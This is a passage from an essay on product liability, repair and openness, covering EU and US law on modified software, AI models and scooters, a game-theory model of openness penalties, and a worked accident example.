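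New York's highest court dealt with this problem in two cases. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-molding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, because it had no duty to build a machine whose safety features nobody could get around. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a grocery store had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and a teenage employee lost a hand. The court held that a manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn about a modification it could foresee.

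The manufacturers in these cases could defend their designs without a lock, but they still faced legal risk when someone else had modified the product. A warning is cheaper than a lock and may be enough, though a cautious company may prefer to prevent the modification altogether.

### When keeping control adds responsibility

A lock can also increase a vendor's liability if it comes with continuing control over the product. The clearest example is the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May. Member states have until 9 December to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

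An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers injuries, including medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses by themselves, so someone rejected by a biased hiring model would need to use another law.

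The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) now explicitly defines software as a product. Its preamble includes software that customers use through the cloud and treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. The directive therefore covers a chatbot on its developer's servers as well as the firmware in a router.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It loses that defense if the defect comes from software or a substantial modification within its control, or from missing safety updates that it could have supplied. A product remains within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can supply software updates, or if it makes or approves a change to the product.

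Suppose a company sells a router in 2027 that uses an encryption method nobody could yet have known was weak. Researchers publish an attack in 2030, and a year later a criminal uses it to destroy a family's files. If the company had no way to update the router, it could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time of sale. If it could still send updates, the court would consider what people knew for as long as the company controlled the router, and that defense would probably fail.

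Giving up the ability to send updates would not reduce a company's liability for flaws that were discoverable when it sold the product, which probably include most programming mistakes. The directive does not itself require updates, but the Cyber Resilience Act will from December 2027. Prighter's *Recital 31* confirms that the EU designed the two laws to complement each other.

The criminal's part in the attack does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, but a court may reduce it if the owner negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage. A disclaimer in the licence does not affect an injured person's claim, so the manufacturer cannot rely on contract terms instead of patching.

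Even if the software is encrypted, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence when a claimant presents a plausible case, while protecting the manufacturer's trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. Courts can also relax the standard of proof when a product's complexity would make the claimant's case excessively difficult to prove. These rules give outsiders some power to inspect a locked product, but only after it has hurt somebody.

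### Changes made outside the manufacturer's control

Someone other than the manufacturer can take over the manufacturer's role by substantially modifying the product. The directive uses the definition of substantial modification in the relevant product safety law, if that law has one. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or raise the level of risk.

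The person who makes such a change becomes liable as a manufacturer only if they then supply the product or put it into service commercially. A workshop that removes the speed limit from electric scooters and sells them would be liable in this way, but an owner who removes it at home for private use would not. The owner could still be liable for negligence under national law. Ordinary repairers are not liable under the directive, and a business that modifies a product is not liable for defects in parts that the modification did not affect.

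The directive gives manufacturers less reason to lock their products than they might think. According to its preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to someone else's component merely by making it technically possible to connect one, or by not forbidding it. Software updates count as components, so a router maker does not consent to whatever firmware an owner installs merely by allowing third-party firmware.

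But a court also has to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, including some kinds of misuse. If a child could remove a scooter's speed limit from a phone menu, a claimant could argue that the scooter was already defective when the company sold it. That risk would give the company a reason to put a narrow lock on the speed limit.

The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who contributes code to OpenWrt is therefore not liable, but a company that sells a router with that code is. Charging for the software makes the activity commercial, and so does collecting personal data for any purpose other than improving security, compatibility or interoperability.

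Open-weight AI models fit this exclusion less clearly. The preamble describes software whose source code is openly shared, but many developers of open-weight models withhold their training code and data. A company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services may also be acting commercially. Courts will have to decide how the exclusion applies in these cases.

### Who is responsible for a modified AI model

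The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and the general-purpose models inside them. A tool that ranks job applicants is a system, and the language model it uses is a general-purpose model. The Act sets safety duties and fines, while the Product Liability Directive covers compensation. The two laws interact because failing to meet mandatory safety requirements can lead a court to presume that a product was defective.

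The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* sets out the rule for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and education. Another company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then no longer has a provider's responsibilities for that particular system.

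The original provider still has to help the new one. Amendments in July 2026 clarified that this help includes sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving targeted access for testing. A provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Draft guidance from May 2026 gives providers another reason to add such a restriction. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, regulators will treat those uses as intended. A contractual exclusion in the terms of use could therefore save the provider a lot of work. But it would not physically stop a customer from building a hiring tool, and a customer who ignored it would have to build the tool without the provider's documentation, which could make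 some products less safe.

These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those that are safety components of regulated products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which includes Article 25 in the third section.

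It can be hard to tell when a change is large enough to make someone the provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) suggests that replacing a high-risk system's filters or other safeguards might be enough. A company could also become the provider without changing any weights, by connecting a general-purpose chatbot to a program that ranks applicants. It is less clear whether the company would become the provider if staff used the chatbot only to summarize applications. The usual test compares a modified system with its original safety assessment, but a general-purpose system normally has no such assessment. Schnurr wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, whose members Apple and Microsoft supported the series it belongs to.

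### The compute threshold for modified models

For general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) considers someone who modifies a model to be its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it uses a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold depends on the type of model:

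| Original model | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| Model with systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵ operations |
| Other general-purpose model | A third of 10²³ operations |

A modifier above the threshold generally has to document only its own changes and the new training data. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier takes on the duties for such models, including assessing risks and notifying the Commission.

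Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing power than the threshold of a third of the original training compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of training data, so a third of the compute usually means about a third of the data. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and someone fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens to make it answer dangerous requests. The threshold would be about 5 trillion tokens, or 500,000 times as many as the modifier used.

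Such a modifier could in principle still count as a provider, because removing the safeguards changes the model's systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) treats the compute figure as a presumption that allows case-by-case judgment. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they exceed the one-third threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

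The Commission shifts responsibility for very large modifications away from the original developer because, it argues, the developer could not reasonably foresee how they would change the risk. This suggests that the developer's own risk assessment should cover smaller, foreseeable modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A developer that takes this seriously has another reason to keep the weights closed. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and releasing a model as open source does not exempt its provider from the systemic-risk duties.

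A developer that keeps its model's weights closed but sells fine-tuning may be responsible for changes that its customers request, because the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who made the modification. This gives the developer a reason to check customers' data and test the results.

### Repairs and AI liability in the United States

American repair laws address manufacturers' fear of blame more directly. Faegre Drinker counted 13 states with right-to-repair laws by July 2026. Several of these laws, including New York's and Colorado's, protect manufacturers from liability for damage that owners or independent shops cause during repairs. If a shop punctures a phone battery while replacing the screen, the manufacturer is not liable for the damage merely because it supplied the screen and the manual. It would presumably still be liable if the battery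 had a manufacturing defect.

These shields weaken the liability argument for refusing to sell parts and tools, but the manufacturer may still have to prove in court that the shop caused the damage. Other rules can help identify who was responsible. Washington, for example, requires independent wheelchair repairers to tell customers that they are not authorized by the manufacturer and whether they use new or used parts from other suppliers. Nevada lets manufacturers offer certification training to independent repairers but not require it as a condition of access.

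Kansas and Texas let manufacturers reimburse the customer or replace the product instead of supplying repair materials. A manufacturer that sincerely believes independent repair is too dangerous can therefore prevent it at its own expense. One that wants the income from repairs has less reason to choose this option.

Congress had not passed a general AI liability law by the end of 2025, so courts relied mainly on state negligence and product liability law. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, in a case about a teenager's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

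California's narrower rule, AB 316, took effect in January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that somebody else caused it. The original developer of an open-weight model could therefore blame the person who removed the safeguards, and the victim could reply that the developer should have foreseen the removal.

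California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required the original developer of the most powerful models to take reasonable care over modified copies. If someone else spent at least $10 million fine-tuning a copy, they would have become its developer instead. Without such a rule, a developer deciding whether to release weights has to guess how a court would divide the blame for harm caused by a modified copy.

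### A model of penalties and openness

Regulation can also reward openness. The AI Act, for example, exempts some open-source models from documentation duties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to study how a developer might respond. The two players are a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it.

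The regulator first sets an openness threshold, *θ*, between 0 and 1, and a penalty, *p*, for any model that falls below it. The developer and the specialist agree on how to divide the revenue. The developer then decides how open to make its model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. Opening the model makes it cheaper to improve and moves some hosting costs to the specialist, but also reduces the developer's revenue and adds costs for documentation and release.

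The developer keeps the model fully closed if

*p* < *θ* × (*δ* × *a*₁ + *a*₀ − *ε* × *a*₁ − *c* × *a*₁)

Here *a*₀ is the model's performance before the specialist improves it, *a*₁ is its performance after, and *δ* is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model. *ε* is the benefit to the developer's reputation from openness, and *c* is the cost of running the model, both per unit of performance. The right-hand side is the developer's net loss from opening its model just enough to meet the threshold, which is the lost revenue plus release costs, minus the gain in reputation and the savings on hosting. If the penalty is smaller than this loss, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty.

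The following invented example uses their equations with *a*₀ = 1, *δ* = 0.6, and both *ε* and *c* at 0.1.

| Threshold | Penalty | Profit if closed | Profit if just open enough | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | Stay closed |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | Open to the threshold |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.20 | −0.02 | Stay closed |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.10 | −0.02 | Withdraw the model |

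Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.3 leads the developer to open its model, but raising the threshold as well cancels the effect. If both are high, the developer would lose money whether the model is open or closed, so it releases nothing. Qiu and colleagues also find that developers of better models generally prefer to keep them closed, since the models earn enough without a specialist's improvements.

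The model leaves out competing developers and safety risks, and it reduces openness to a single number. Its penalty is a regulatory cost for being closed, not compensation after an accident, but accident liability is easy to add. If opening exposed the developer to an extra 0.1 in expected damages, its profit from opening in the second row would fall from 0.24 to 0.14, so it would stay closed and earn 0.20. A government that rewards openness in one law could therefore cancel the effect with a liability rule in another.

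### One accident in three versions

Suppose an electric scooter sold in the EU in 2027 is meant to slow down automatically at pedestrian crossings. At one crossing it doesn't, and the rider breaks a pedestrian's leg, which costs the pedestrian €40,000.

In the first version, the scooter is locked and only the manufacturer can change its software. The manufacturer learned of a fault in the crossing detector months earlier but did not send an update. The manufacturer would almost certainly have to pay compensation, because the defect was in software within its control. A modification by the rider can't be to blame, and the licence can't exclude the claim. This liability gives the manufacturer a reason to fix faults faster. Since nobody else can supply the update, the manufacturer might also let independent researchers look for faults before anyone is injured.

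In the second version, the scooter is open and the rider has installed software that turns off automatic slowing. The pedestrian can sue the rider for negligence, and the rider or an insurer would probably pay. The manufacturer has a good defense if it did not approve the change and the original software was safe. But the pedestrian might argue that the feature was too easy to disable, or that the manufacturer could still have sent an update to restore it. If a rental company had made the change, it would probably be liable as a manufacturer.

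After the second accident, the manufacturer has reason to protect the slowing feature, but liability is a weak argument for locking everything. In the earlier scooter example, the full lock prevented only 20 more harmful modifications a year than the narrow one. If each cost the manufacturer an average of $20,000 in legal fees and damages, the full lock would save it $400,000 a year. The extra $13 million in protected revenue would explain the choice much better.

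In the third version, a small company fine-tunes an open-weight model to recognize crossings and sells scooters that use it. The fine-tuning makes the model worse at recognizing crossings in the dark. The small company would have to pay as the scooter's manufacturer, even though it used far too little computing power to become the model's provider under the AI Act. The original developer would be outside the directive if it released the model as non-commercial open-source software. If the release was commercial, the developer could still argue that the fine-tuning introduced the defect.

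If the original weights already had the defect and the release was commercial, the pedestrian could claim the full amount from either company. If the small company has gone bankrupt, the developer may be the only one able to pay. The developer might respond by testing its next model more thoroughly and publishing its known weaknesses, or it might keep the weights closed. Closing them would reduce its exposure to other companies' mistakes, but it would then run the model itself and be responsible for updating it.
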